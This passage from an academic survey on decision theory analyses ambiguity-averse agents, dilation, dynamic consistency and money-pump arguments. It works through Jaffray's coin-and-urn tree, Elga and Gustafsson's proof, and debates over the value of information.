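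Topey objects that a difference of this kind does not matter when beliefs are precise. Suppose Mark is 0.3 confident that Amanda came to a party. Tomorrow he will learn either that she came if and only if Becky did, or that she came if and only if Carl did, and either piece of news will make him 0.5 confident that she came. The two later states differ, because one links Amanda to Becky and the other to Carl, yet it seems clear that he should raise his confidence to 0.5 today.

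Joyce's point has some force for the matching bet before the toss. The urn that gives the bet no chance of winning after heads gives it a chance of 2/3 after tails. An agent who ignored this would treat a chance of exactly 1/3 as though it might be 0. But Joyce's point does not help the agent once the coin has landed. She then compares bets by their lowest chances of winning, and the lowest chance for the bet with the bonus is 0 whether the coin landed heads or tails. She will abandon the matching plan even if Joyce is right that her two later states of belief are different.

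Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* (2023) derives a version of dilation without representing beliefs by numbers. The agent judges only whether she is at least as confident in one proposition as in another. She considers a fair coin and a second coin, black on one side and grey on the other, whose bias she doesn't know. She is equally confident in heads and tails but makes no comparison between black and grey. She then learns either that heads came up if and only if black did, or that heads came up if and only if grey did.

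To update on a piece of evidence, she compares two propositions by how she previously compared their conjunctions with that evidence. Suppose she learns that heads came up if and only if black did, and remains equally confident in heads and tails. Then:

1. She was already equally confident in "heads and black" and "tails and grey".
2. These are the cases in which heads is true without grey, and grey without heads. Eva and Stern assume that equal confidence in the cases where two propositions differ implies equal confidence in the propositions themselves, so she was equally confident in heads and grey.
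3. By the same reasoning, she was equally confident in tails and black.
4. Since she was equally confident in heads and tails, she was equally confident in black and grey, which contradicts the initial description of her.

So she must lose her opinion about the fair coin, and the same argument applies if she learns the opposite. Dropping the assumption in step 2 is not a good way to avoid this, because Eva and Stern show that she could then lose the opinion merely by learning how the second coin landed.

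They consider three possible solutions but endorse none. The agent could initially decline to treat heads and tails as equally likely, although she knows the coin is fair. She could compare black and grey without evidence. Or she could deny that she must defer to opinions she knows she will hold later.

Eva and Stern's argument is about belief, but Jaffray's agent changes her choice. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) use a similar observation to derive a change in preference. Their agent prefers a bet on H, whose chance is less ambiguous, to a bet on U, and also prefers a bet against H to a bet against U. She then learns whether H and U have the same truth value.

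If they agree, bets on H and on U pay the same, and so do bets against them, so she is indifferent within each pair. If they disagree, a bet on H pays the same as a bet against U, and a bet on U pays the same as a bet against H. If she still prefers the bet on H to the bet on U, she must also prefer the bet against U to the bet against H, which reverses her original preference in that pair. Otherwise, she has lost her original preference in the first pair. So in at least one pair, she no longer prefers the less ambiguous bet, whichever answer she gets.

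The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive and that she disregards possibilities her evidence has ruled out. It does not depend on a capacity, a set of probabilities or any particular rule for updating them.

### Raiffa's advice to toss a coin

The hedge in Jaffray's example goes back to Howard Raiffa's 1961 reply to Ellsberg. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, explains it with two urns. The first has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second has 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Many people would rather bet on the first urn. Raiffa pointed out that they could bet on the second and let a fair coin choose the colour. Whichever ball they draw, the coin has a 1/2 chance of matching its colour, so the bet is as good as one on the first urn.

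In the three-colour urn, using a fair coin to choose between a bet on black and a bet on yellow gives a 1/3 chance of winning, the same as a bet on red. If Raiffa is right, someone who can bet on either black or yellow has no reason to pay extra for a bet on red.

Saito identifies three assumptions in this argument. First, the bettor must be free to choose the colour. Ellsberg had already noted that this was not the case in his questions, and someone offered only a bet on black has no other bet to combine it with. Second, she must believe that the coin removes the uncertainty. Third, she must be willing to abide by the result of the toss. If she slightly prefers one colour and the toss gives her the other, she may not go through with the bet.

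Jaffray's tree makes it especially hard for the agent to abide by the coin's result. Down is Raiffa's coin toss with a binding result, while the matching plan leaves her free to reconsider after the toss. If she could then bet only on black or yellow, she would be indifferent between them and willing to follow the coin. But she can also bet on red, which she now prefers to either.

Saito cites two results on what the hedge requires. Kuzmics (2013) found that an agent behaves as if she were neutral towards ambiguity if she can randomise in her head, can commit to the result and believes that randomising removes the uncertainty. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2014) found that a dynamically consistent agent has no preference for randomising. Jaffray's agent has that preference before the toss, but she cannot commit herself if she moves Up.

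### Whether the coin or the urn comes first

The agent can value a bet that depends on both a coin and an urn in two ways. She can calculate as if the urn were resolved first, averaging the payoffs over the two sides of the coin for each colour and then applying her capacity to the colours. Or she can calculate as if the coin were resolved first, applying her capacity to the colours for each side of the coin and then averaging the two values.

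For the matching bet without its bonus, the two orders give very different results.

- Urn first: the average payoff is 0 if the ball is red, 50 if it is black and 50 if it is yellow. The value is 50 × ν(black or yellow) = 33.3.
- Coin first: the value is ½ × 100 × ν(black) + ½ × 100 × ν(yellow) = 0.

With an additive probability, the order would make no difference. Schmeidler's framework, adapted from one by Anscombe and Aumann, uses the urn-first order. There, a bet assigns a lottery to each state of the urn, so two bets are identical if their lotteries match in every state.

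Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, think this is too restrictive. Their example has a coin and an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. A "diagonal" bet pays 10 if the coin lands heads and the ball is red, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is black. In Schmeidler's framework, the agent must give this bet the same value as a bet on heads. But if the coin is tossed first, either result leaves the agent with a bet on a colour whose probability is unknown, so the diagonal bet is as ambiguous as a bet on red. Monet and Vergopoulos give conditions on preferences that produce this second valuation, which they call expected Choquet utility.

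The two orders also correspond to different attitudes towards mixing. Schmeidler's ambiguity-averse agent likes to let a coin decide between two equally good ambiguous bets, because this reduces her exposure to the urn. The agent in Monet and Vergopoulos's model dislikes letting the urn decide between two equally good unambiguous bets, because this increases her exposure to the urn. The diagonal bet is both a coin toss that decides between bets on red and black and a draw from the urn that decides between bets on heads and tails.

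The five strategies in Jaffray's tree have these values at the start:

| Strategy | Urn first | Coin first |
|---|---|---|
| Down | 34.3 | 1 |
| Up, then red after either toss | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Up, then black after heads and yellow after tails | 35.3 | 2 |
| Up, then black after heads and red after tails | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| Up, then red after heads and yellow after tails | 17.7 | 17.7 |

An agent who puts the coin first moves Up and bets on red, as planned. At the start, she values each plan by averaging the values she will give it after the toss, so the toss cannot change her ranking in a way she hasn't already accounted for. Jaffray's agent puts the urn first at the start, but if she moves Up, she sees the coin before choosing her bet. This change of order partway through the tree reverses her preferences.

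Putting the coin first has its own drawback. Suppose the agent must choose between the bet on red, which she values at 33.3, and the matching bet with a bonus of 30, which she values at 30. She takes red, even though both bets have exactly a 1/3 chance of winning under every composition of the urn, and the matching bet pays 30 more whether she wins or loses. She does not violate strict dominance, because red pays more in some states, but it is hard to see what she gains by refusing the bonus. A maxmin agent makes the same choice if her set of probabilities lets the composition of the urn vary with the coin.

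Monet and Vergopoulos regard both orders as plausible and think the right one depends on the application. They also note that many problems do not specify the order. In Jaffray's tree, the agent sees the coin before the ball if she moves Up, but this does not determine how she should value Down, where she makes no decision between the two pieces of news. If she cares only about what a plan pays in each state, the order of the news should not affect how she values Down.

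### A second coin

In Jaffray's tree, privately tossing another coin after seeing heads does not restore the hedge the agent had before the first toss. She can now bet only on red or on black, and neither bet pays the prize if the ball is yellow, so mixing them does not protect her against an urn with many yellow balls. If she lets a random device choose black with probability r and red otherwise, her lowest expected payoff is 33.3 − 31.3r, which is highest when she always bets on red (r = 0).

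If she could bet on red, black or yellow however the coin landed, with the bonus of 2 on both black and yellow, she could use a second fair coin to choose between black and yellow. That would give her a chance of exactly 1/3 plus the bonus, for a value of 35.3, compared with 33.3 for red. If she could commit to the second coin's result, moving Up would be worth 35.3 and moving Down only 34.3, so she would move Up. Jaffray's example therefore depends on limiting the bets available after the toss as well as on dilation.

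Only some models let the agent value the second coin in this way. A maxmin agent can do so if she treats the coin as independent of the draw under every composition of the urn. So can an agent in Schmeidler's framework, which averages over the coin before applying the capacity. An agent who puts the coin before the draw values the randomised bet at only 2. A Choquet agent with a convex capacity over the coin and the ball together cannot use the coin as a hedge either, since by Klibanoff's result she would have no ambiguity aversion and so no reason to hedge.

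Saito allows for intermediate cases. In this model, a number δ from 0 to 1 measures how strongly the agent believes that her own randomising removes the uncertainty. She values a randomised choice at δ times its urn-first value plus 1 − δ times its coin-first value. The second coin is then worth

δ × 35.3 + (1 − δ) × 2 = 2 + 33.3δ.

She prefers this to the red bet only if δ is above 0.94. If she treats the matching bet as a known chance of 1/3, Down is worth 34.3, and she prefers Up only if δ is above 0.97. With e = 10 the bonuses are larger, and she moves Up if δ is above 0.7.

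Even an agent with δ = 1 has to act on the second coin without reconsidering. If she sees that the toss selected black and she can still switch to red, she will. She might then want to toss a third coin, but if there is a last toss, she will bet on red after it, so by backward induction every earlier toss is useless too. To keep the hedge, she has to place her bet before she sees the second coin, for example by telling someone else to toss it and bet on the colour it selects.

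## How far the result extends beyond this example

Jaffray's agent is extremely cautious, and her decision tree includes a coin. An agent who does not focus on worst cases can also end up with a dominated strategy, and so can one who faces a tree without a coin.

### Other agents and other trees

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain ambiguity aversion by how people value chances. If an agent values a 50% chance of a prize at more than half the value of the prize itself, the agent will prefer a known middling chance to one that may be high or low.

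The *smooth ambiguity* model describes an agent of this kind. She assigns a probability to each possible composition of the urn. For each composition, she takes the expected payoff of a bet, applies a concave function such as the square root, and then averages the results. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the urn holds 0 or 60 black balls. After heads in Jaffray's tree, with e = 1, she compares two bets:

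- The red bet has an expected payoff of 33.3 under both compositions, so it is as good as a sure 33.3.
- The bet on black with its bonus has an expected payoff of 2 or 68.7. The average of the square roots is 4.85, so the bet is as good as a sure 4.85² = 23.5.

She takes the red bet, and she takes it after tails for the same reason. She moves Down because it has an expected payoff of 34.3 under both compositions. A bonus of 8.3 instead of 2 would make the bet on black as good to her as the red bet, whereas Jaffray's very cautious agent would need a bonus of 33.3. She still gives up 1 in every state.

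Siniscalchi's two-stage problem can produce the same result without a coin. In that problem, the maxmin agent values waiting at only 33.3 because she knows she will not bet on black as planned. Suppose a chance to commit to the bet on black for a fee of 1 replaces the safe option. The commitment pays 99 if the ball is black or yellow and −1 if it is red, so she values it at 65.7 and accepts. Waiting and then betting on black would have paid 1 more in every state.

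This construction works whenever a sophisticated agent strictly prefers one plan at the start but foresees that she will follow another. Someone can offer her the first plan as a binding bet, for a fee too small to reverse her initial preference. She accepts, even though the same plan without the fee strictly dominates the bet. In Jaffray's tree, Down is the binding bet, and the fee is the difference between the two bonuses. The scope of the result therefore depends on which agents are dynamically inconsistent.

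### Why the Ellsberg choices lead to inconsistency

The sure-thing principle links Ellsberg's choices to dynamic inconsistency. Let f and g be two bets that pay the same if an event E fails. Let f* and g* be the same two bets with that common payoff changed to a different one. The principle requires the agent to prefer f to g if and only if she prefers f* to g*.

An agent who is both separable and dynamically consistent must obey it, provided that she also accepts reduction and so values plans only by their payoffs in each state:

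1. Suppose she prefers f to g at the start. Put her in a tree where she learns whether E holds and, if it does, chooses between f and g. By reduction, she prefers the plan to choose f.
2. By dynamic consistency, she still prefers f to g when she learns that E holds.
3. Once she knows that E holds, f* offers the same payoffs as f, and g* the same as g. By separability, she now prefers f* to g*.
4. She must therefore have preferred f* to g* at the start. If she had preferred g* or been indifferent, dynamic consistency would have preserved that ranking when she learned E.

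Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, proves that an agent who satisfies dynamic consistency, consequentialism and some other weak axioms maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule.

Ellsberg's choices violate the sure-thing principle, so someone who makes them and accepts reduction must give up separability or dynamic consistency. If she keeps separability and plans ahead, there is a decision tree in which she will pay for a binding bet.

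Jaffray's agent also violates the principle when E is the event that the coin lands heads. If she plans at the start to bet on yellow after tails, she prefers black to red after heads, because the plan with black is worth 35.3 and the plan with red is worth 17.7. If she plans to bet on red after tails, she prefers red to black after heads, because the plan with red is worth 33.3 and the plan with black is worth 17.7.

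These values also violate *decomposability*, a weaker condition that *The 'Sure-Thing Principle' and the Optimality of Consistent Plans* (Grant, Roorda and Yang, 2022) takes up as another way to make Savage's idea precise. Suppose an agent would gain neither by switching from one plan to another only when an event holds, nor by switching only when it fails. Decomposability requires that she not gain by switching in both cases. In Jaffray's tree, the plan to bet on red whichever way the coin lands is worth 33.3. Switching to the bet with the bonus after only one outcome of the toss lowers the value to 17.7, but switching after both outcomes raises it to 35.3.

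This failure can be a problem even for an agent who gives up separability. Grant and colleagues consider an agent who ranks her later options by how her initial preferences rank the whole plan, including its payoffs on branches that did not occur. They prove that every plan she is willing to carry out is best at the start if and only if those initial preferences satisfy decomposability. In Jaffray's tree, she is willing to carry out the matching plan, but also the plan to bet on red whichever way the coin lands, because planning to bet on red after one result makes her want to bet on red after the other. If she expects to follow the red plan, she will still move Down.

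### Earlier general results

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, considers decision trees with both known chances and states of unknown probability. He requires the agent to behave in the remaining part of a tree as she would if it were a separate problem, and to choose consequences that do not depend on the tree's structure. Hammond calls the second requirement consequentialism, but it is stronger than separability. From these premises, he derives a preference ordering that satisfies a form of the sure-thing principle. If the agent's behaviour is also continuous, she must maximise expected utility.

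Jaffray's agent violates Hammond's second requirement. She would take the matching plan if she chose among all five strategies in one step, but in the tree she takes Down. Anyone who thinks that the structure of a tree may matter will not accept the requirement as an argument against her. Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, criticises Hammond's argument and proposes a related argument, based on sure losses, that is closer to Jaffray's.

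The counterpart of the sure-thing principle for known chances is *independence*. It requires an agent's preference or indifference between two bets to stay the same when a device with known chances mixes each with the same third bet. Jaffray's agent is indifferent between a bet on black and a bet on yellow, each worth 0. If a fair coin mixes each with a bet on yellow, the first becomes a hedge worth 33.3, while the second remains a bet on yellow worth 0. Her preference for the hedge, which makes the matching bet attractive, therefore violates independence.

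Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, restates Hammond's theorem to make its hidden assumptions explicit. An agent who has complete, transitive and continuous preferences and accepts reduction and separability is dynamically consistent if and only if her preferences satisfy independence. If her preferences violate independence, she must therefore give up dynamic consistency, separability or reduction.

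Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, gives an argument closer to Jaffray's. As Elga and Gustafsson summarise it, the argument concerns agents with complete preferences over bets whose prizes are lotteries with known chances. These agents value compound lotteries by their overall chances, respect stochastic dominance and satisfy a continuity condition, but violate independence. If they choose by backward induction, they can end up with a lottery they initially considered worse than something they could have guaranteed. Seidenfeld calls this sequential incoherence.

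The argument depends on the principle that replacing an option at a later decision point with one the agent finds equally good there should not affect whether a plan is acceptable. Jaffray's tree shows why an ambiguity-averse agent might object. After heads, the bet on black with its bonus is worth the same to her as a sure 2, and so is the bet on yellow with its bonus after tails. But replacing both bets with a sure 2 lowers the plan's value to her at the start from 35.3 to 2.

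In *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, Rabinowicz says it is natural to complain that the principle begs the question against someone who rejects independence. Seidenfeld answered with a separate proof of the principle, but Rabinowicz disputes that proof.

Seidenfeld allowed some departures from expected utility maximisation. According to the *Editors' Note* on the 1988 exchange, he would give up the requirement that preferences be complete, as the philosopher Isaac Levi had proposed, because doing so does not lead to the same incoherence. McClennen preferred to give up independence. Hammond, who replied in *Orderly Decision Theory* (1988), opposed both changes.

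Mark Machina also works with known chances in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989). Elga and Gustafsson credit him with showing that agents who violate independence or related separability conditions can choose a plan that pays less than another available plan, whatever happens. To solve this problem, Machina gave up separability over time and kept the preferences that violate independence.

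In *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs Must Be Bayesian* (1993), Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton modify Savage's postulates, drop the sure-thing principle and add dynamic consistency, without assuming known chances. The agent must then act on a single probability for each event, which rules out Ellsberg's choices. An ambiguity-averse agent who satisfies their other postulates must therefore be dynamically inconsistent. Under one of those postulates, the size of the prize must not change which of two events an agent would rather bet on. Elga and Gustafsson note that some theorists reject this postulate, so the theorem does not cover every ambiguity-averse agent.

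### Elga and Gustafsson's argument

Elga and Gustafsson do not need lotteries with known chances, the postulate about the size of the prize, or the stronger kind of backward induction. As before, their agent prefers a bet on a less ambiguous proposition, H, to a bet on a more ambiguous one, U, and prefers a bet against H to a bet against U. Both preferences are strict, but they only have to hold for at least one pair of prizes.

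Ellsberg's four bets fit this pattern if H is "the ball is red" and U is "the ball is black". The bet against red pays on black or yellow, and the bet against black pays on red or yellow.

The main premise is *Learning Elimination*. Once the agent has learned something, her preference between two bets depends only on their payoffs in the states that remain possible. For example, if she learns that the number drawn in a lottery is 5 or 18, she can compare two tickets by looking only at what they pay on 5 and 18. Learning Elimination is a form of separability, but it applies to her preferences after she learns something, whereas the sure-thing principle applies to her initial preferences. Someone can therefore accept Learning Elimination without accepting the sure-thing principle, as many theories of ambiguity do.

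The agent is about to learn whether H and U have the same truth value. If they do, she becomes indifferent within each pair of bets. If they do not, the completeness of her preferences leaves two cases:

1. She finds the bet on U at least as good as the bet on H. Let X be the bet on H and Y the bet on U.
2. She prefers the bet on H to the bet on U. She must then prefer the bet against U to the bet against H, because a bet against one proposition now pays the same as a bet on the other. Let X be the bet against H and Y the bet against U.

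In both cases she preferred X at the start, but finds Y at least as good whichever answer she gets.

Learning Elimination applies only to news that the agent did not already treat as impossible, so the proof has to show that she treated neither answer as impossible. If she had treated "same" as impossible, she would have been indifferent between a bet on H and a bet against U, and between a bet on U and a bet against H, and her two initial preferences would contradict each other. If she had treated "different" as impossible, she would have been indifferent between bets on H and on U, which contradicts her first preference.

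In the three-colour urn, "red" and "black" have the same truth value only when the ball is yellow, which makes both false. The agent in Elga and Gustafsson's proof is therefore about to learn whether the ball is yellow, as in Siniscalchi's problem. She initially prefers red to black when yellow pays nothing, but prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow when yellow pays 100. After learning "not yellow", she prefers red to black under the generalised Bayesian and optimistic rules, which reverses the second preference. Under the Dempster–Shafer rule, she prefers black to red, which reverses the first.

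Elga and Gustafsson turn the reversal into a loss by adding small penalties to X. Let X⁻ be X with a small penalty in every state, and X⁻⁻ be X⁻ with a further penalty. The penalties are small enough that the agent still prefers X⁻⁻ to Y at the start. After either answer, however, she finds Y at least as good as X, so she strictly prefers Y to X⁻.

She begins with X⁻. She can exchange it for X⁻⁻ and end the problem, or she can learn whether H and U have the same truth value and then choose between X⁻ and Y. She foresees that she will choose Y whatever she learns. Since she currently prefers X⁻⁻ to Y, she makes the exchange, although she could have kept X⁻ by refusing every offer.

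In 1961, Ellsberg denied that ambiguity-averse behaviour amounts to "throwing away utility", as it would if it led someone to choose strongly dominated strategies. He was right about agents who choose a whole strategy once and for all. Elga and Gustafsson reply that, under very general conditions, his denial fails when agents choose in stages.

### Jaffray's tree has the same form

Jaffray's 1998 tree has the same structure as Elga and Gustafsson's, although they do not mention him in their survey of earlier work. In his tree, X is the matching bet plus 2e, Y is the red bet, and the event the agent learns about is heads. Down is X with a penalty of e. The table shows the general tree, a version with the three-colour urn and penalties of 1, and Jaffray's tree with e = 1. The numbers are the maxmin agent's values at the start.

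| | General tree | Urn without a coin | Jaffray's tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she learns if she waits | Whether H and U have the same truth value | Whether the ball is yellow | How the coin lands |
| What she could have kept | X⁻ | Black or yellow, less 1: 65.7 | Matching bet plus 2: 35.3 |
| What she would choose after learning it | Y | Red or yellow: 33.3 | Red: 33.3 |
| What she takes to avoid that choice | X⁻⁻ | Black or yellow, less 2: 64.7 | Matching bet plus 1: 34.3 |

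Jaffray needs only one penalty because the agent strictly prefers the red bet whether the coin lands heads or tails. In the urn without a coin, she is indifferent between X and Y if the ball is yellow, so that example needs the first penalty to make her choose Y in that case too.

The trees also differ in why the agent changes her mind. In Elga and Gustafsson's tree, Y is the more ambiguous bet at the start, and the agent comes to find it at least as good as X. In Jaffray's tree, neither X nor Y is ambiguous at the start, since the matching bet and the red bet each have a 1/3 chance of winning. The toss then makes only the matching bet ambiguous.

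With only two colours, a coin toss can serve as the news in Elga and Gustafsson's proof. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Monet and Vergopoulos's diagonal bet wins if the coin lands heads and the ball is red, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is black. Let H be "the diagonal bet wins" and U be "the ball is red". H and U are both true or both false exactly when the coin lands heads. The agent prefers a bet on H to a bet on U, and a bet against H to a bet against U, because H has a chance of exactly 1/2. Seeing the coin must therefore reverse at least one of these preferences in the weak sense of the proof.

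A naive agent, who does not predict her own later choices, can also suffer the loss. She avoids a dominated strategy in Jaffray's original tree, but Elga and Gustafsson give a variant of their argument in which she chooses one. Jaffray's tree can be changed in the same way, so that Down gives the red bet plus a bonus of 1, worth 34.3. She moves Up because she intends to follow the matching plan, worth 35.3, but after the toss she bets on red. She then has the red bet without the bonus, which pays 1 less in every state than Down would have paid.

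### Which assumptions a defender could reject

The argument for a sophisticated agent rests on these assumptions, in addition to her two initial preferences:

- She values bets and plans by their outcomes in each state.
- Her preferences are complete and transitive before and after she learns anything, and her preferences among outcomes do not change.
- She satisfies Learning Elimination.
- A penalty always makes a bet worse, and some penalty is small enough not to reverse a given strict preference.
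- She chooses rationally, by her preferences at the time, wherever she can arrive without having made an irrational choice.
- She knows all of this and the structure of the tree, and takes her predicted choices into account.

The result still holds if one of the two initial preferences is weak instead of strict, provided the agent also satisfies a dominance condition. This condition requires her to consider a bet worse overall if it is made worse in every state of an event that she does not treat as impossible.

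The assumption about rational choice is modest. Some critics of backward induction object that an agent who has just chosen irrationally may do so again. Elga and Gustafsson avoid this objection by supposing, for contradiction, that waiting is rational. The agent would then choose Y, which is worse than X⁻⁻ when judged from the start, so waiting was not rational. The same reasoning applies in Jaffray's tree, because moving Down ends the problem and the agent never has to predict what she would do after a mistake.

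The assumption about penalties excludes someone who uses ambiguity only to break ties. She would take red over black when the two bets were otherwise equally good, but any bonus on black would make her switch, so she would not pay anything to avoid ambiguity. She would carry out the matching plan and lose nothing.

Some theories of ambiguity reject completeness. Suppose an agent prefers one bet to another only if it has a higher expected utility under every probability in her set. She does not rank red against black, because red is better if the urn has fewer than 30 black balls and worse if it has more, so she lacks the first initial preference. In Jaffray's tree, she may carry out the matching plan after the toss, since she does not prefer red to the bet with the bonus. For such agents, Elga and Gustafsson rely on a separate argument in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that incomplete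 preferences also make an agent exploitable.

Another possibility is to reject Learning Elimination and let payoffs on past branches affect later preferences. In the urn example, the payoff on yellow could then influence the agent's choice between red and black even after she learns that the ball is not yellow. This can allow her to stick to her initial plan, but she has to explain why a payoff she can no longer receive should matter.

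Bradley and Stefánsson find reduction the least compelling assumption in a staged version of Ellsberg's urn. An agent who will learn something about the urn before she bets is in a different position from one who bets immediately, even if the payoffs are the same. They also think someone who values known chances can reasonably want to bet before a coin lands.

Rejecting reduction in this way can remove the inconsistency in Jaffray's tree without preventing the dominated choice. Suppose the agent values a plan that involves later choices by averaging the values it will have after the toss, but values a bet she places now by its chance of winning now. The matching plan is then worth 2, the plan to bet on red is worth 33.3, and Down is worth 34.3. She moves Down, even though the matching plan still pays 1 more in every state, and she never changes her mind about which plan is best.

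Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, challenges the usual definition of dynamic consistency, arguing that consistency should concern the contingencies the agent herself envisages, which may differ from the events in the theorist's model. Under this definition, dynamic consistency is compatible with separability and with preferences that violate expected utility.

A defender could also limit the trees that the agent may face. Epstein and Schneider (2003) study agents who have sets of probabilities and receive information in a fixed order. Such an agent can be both separable and dynamically consistent if her set satisfies a condition called rectangularity. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, use a similar condition to characterise when the smooth model can have both properties.

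Beliefs that avoid a problem in one tree may still create one in another. If the agent's set of probabilities lets the composition of the urn vary with the coin, she values Down at only 1 and moves Up in Jaffray's tree. But she still makes Ellsberg's choices about the colours, so learning whether the ball is yellow will reverse one of those choices. Hammond's (2022) requirements in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* cover every finite decision tree, so an agent cannot satisfy them by fitting her beliefs to just one.

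## Whether the better strategy was open to the agent

Jaffray's agent could take every step of the matching plan, but she leaves the plan out of her comparison because she knows she would not carry it out. She gave up 1 in every state for nothing if the plan was a real option, but did as well as she could if it was not. Economists and philosophers have debated this question mostly through related examples, in which an agent pays to avoid information or turns down two bets that together guarantee a profit.

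### Paying to look and paying not to look

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), published as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that Ellsberg's choices are mistakes. They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the agent would not regret it after someone took her through an analysis of the decision without giving her new information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think Ellsberg's choices seem reasonable only because people consider them outside decision trees.

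In one of their trees, with the colours renamed and the prizes scaled up to 100, the agent can take a bet on red or yellow at no cost, or pay 1 to learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is yellow, she gets 100. Otherwise, she chooses whether to bet on red or on black for a prize of 100.

| Strategy | Red | Black | Yellow | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bet on red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 |
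| Pay to look, then bet on red | 99 | −1 | 99 | 32.3 |
| Pay to look, then bet on black | −1 | 99 | 99 | 65.7 |

A naive agent pays to look, intending to bet on black. If the ball is not yellow, she now values the bet on red at 32.3 and the bet on black at −1, so she bets on red. She ends up with 1 less in every state than if she had taken the bet on red or yellow.

This assumes that she updates each probability in her set by Bayes' rule. Under the Dempster–Shafer rule she would bet on black as planned, but she would end up following a dominated strategy in a similar tree where yellow pays nothing. There she can bet on black for free, or pay 1 to learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing between red and black. She pays, intending to bet on red, but switches to black if the ball is not yellow, so she has paid 1 for a bet she could have had for free.

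A sophisticated agent avoids the loss. In the tree shown in the table, she foresees that she would bet on red after looking, compares 33.3 with 32.3, and takes the free bet. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that sophistication "escapes the paradox of choosing dominated acts", but they object that it makes people refuse free information.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein show this with a tree without fees. The agent can stay ignorant and choose between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black or yellow. Or she can first learn whether the ball is yellow and, if it is not, choose between red and black. Looking does not change what either bet pays. If she stays ignorant, she will bet on black or yellow, worth 66.7. If she looks, she will bet on red, which makes looking worth only 33.3 at the start, so she prefers not to look. They compare her to a statistician who chooses not to examine all the data. They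 find this especially strange in a theory meant for people who lack reliable information, since they would expect such people to value information at least as much as anyone else.

She has not yet chosen a dominated strategy, because staying ignorant and betting on black or yellow pays the same as looking and then betting on black. But suppose staying ignorant costs 1.

| Strategy | Red | Black | Yellow | Value at the start |
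|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay to stay ignorant, then bet on red or yellow | 99 | −1 | 99 | 32.3 |
| Pay to stay ignorant, then bet on black or yellow | −1 | 99 | 99 | 65.7 |
| Look, then bet on red | 100 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Look, then bet on black | 0 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 |

The sophisticated agent pays the fee, just as she would pay for a binding bet on black. She does so even though looking and then betting on black would give her 1 more in every state. She would pay any fee below 33.3.

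Al-Najjar and Weinstein say that someone willing to pay not to see evidence should find this behaviour untenable, but they treat it as a different fault from choosing a dominated strategy. Jaffray classes it as a clear case of choosing one. Free information can only add to the strategies an agent can carry out, since she can always look and then do what she would have done without looking. If she pays to stay ignorant, she could have taken the same actions after looking and kept the fee. Sophistication therefore protects her when she must pay to look, but not when she pays to avoid looking.

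### Liking a plan and being able to follow it

Siniscalchi replied to Al-Najjar and Weinstein in the same journal issue, in *Two out of three ain't bad*. The title refers to separability, dynamic consistency and full freedom to represent attitudes to ambiguity, which a theorist cannot have all at once. Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency.

His main point is that wanting to commit to a bet is different from wanting to choose it later. When the agent decides whether to look, she does not also decide what to bet on afterwards. The plan "look, then bet on black" amounts to a different tree, one without the bet on red. By valuing the plan at 66.7, she expresses a wish to be in that tree, which does not conflict with her later preference for red.

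Her decision not to look does not show that she dislikes information, because looking would also mean choosing her bet with her later preferences instead of her present ones. Siniscalchi compares this to someone who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a sure 2. That person need not like risk, because the gamble also has a higher expected payoff. To test whether the agent dislikes information itself, we would have to let her commit to any of the four strategies. If there were no fee and she could commit to black in both cases, she would be indifferent between looking and not looking. An agent with complete and transitive preferences who can commit to any plan never loses by receiving information, because she can commit to ignoring it.

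Siniscalchi also points out that the information in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's tree has no use, since every plan that involves looking has an equivalent that does not. He changes the tree to make the information useful. If the agent stays ignorant, she can bet on red or yellow, worth 33.3, or on black alone, worth 0. If she looks, she can choose between these bets after learning whether the ball is yellow. She could then plan to bet on red or yellow if the ball is yellow and on black if it is not, which is worth 66.7. If she could commit to this plan, the information would be worth 33.3. But she can't commit, and she knows that she will bet on red or yellow whatever she learns. Looking is therefore worth 33.3 in total, the same as staying ignorant, so the information has no value to her.

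In another example, from Siniscalchi's 2011 article, information keeps some of its value. The agent must guess which of two possibilities, α and β, is true, and wins 100 if she is right. She can first see a signal that points to α or β. Every probability distribution in her set assigns probability ε to the signal wrongly pointing to α and ε to it wrongly pointing to β. The remaining probability can be split in any way between the two cases in which the signal is right. With ε = 0.1, the signal has exactly an 80% chance of being right.

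| What she does | Lowest chance of winning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses without seeing the signal | 10% | 10 |
| Sees the signal and follows it | 80% | 80 |
| Sees the signal and guesses the opposite | 20% | 20 |

Before seeing the signal, she wants to follow it. But if it points to α, the worst case is that it is never right when it does so, and following it would give her no chance of winning. If she guesses β instead, her chance is at least 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. She therefore guesses β, and for the same reason she guesses α if the signal points to β. As with the matching bet, learning which case she is in has dilated a known chance. Her chance of winning by following the signal was exactly 80%, and now it could be anywhere from 0 to 89%.

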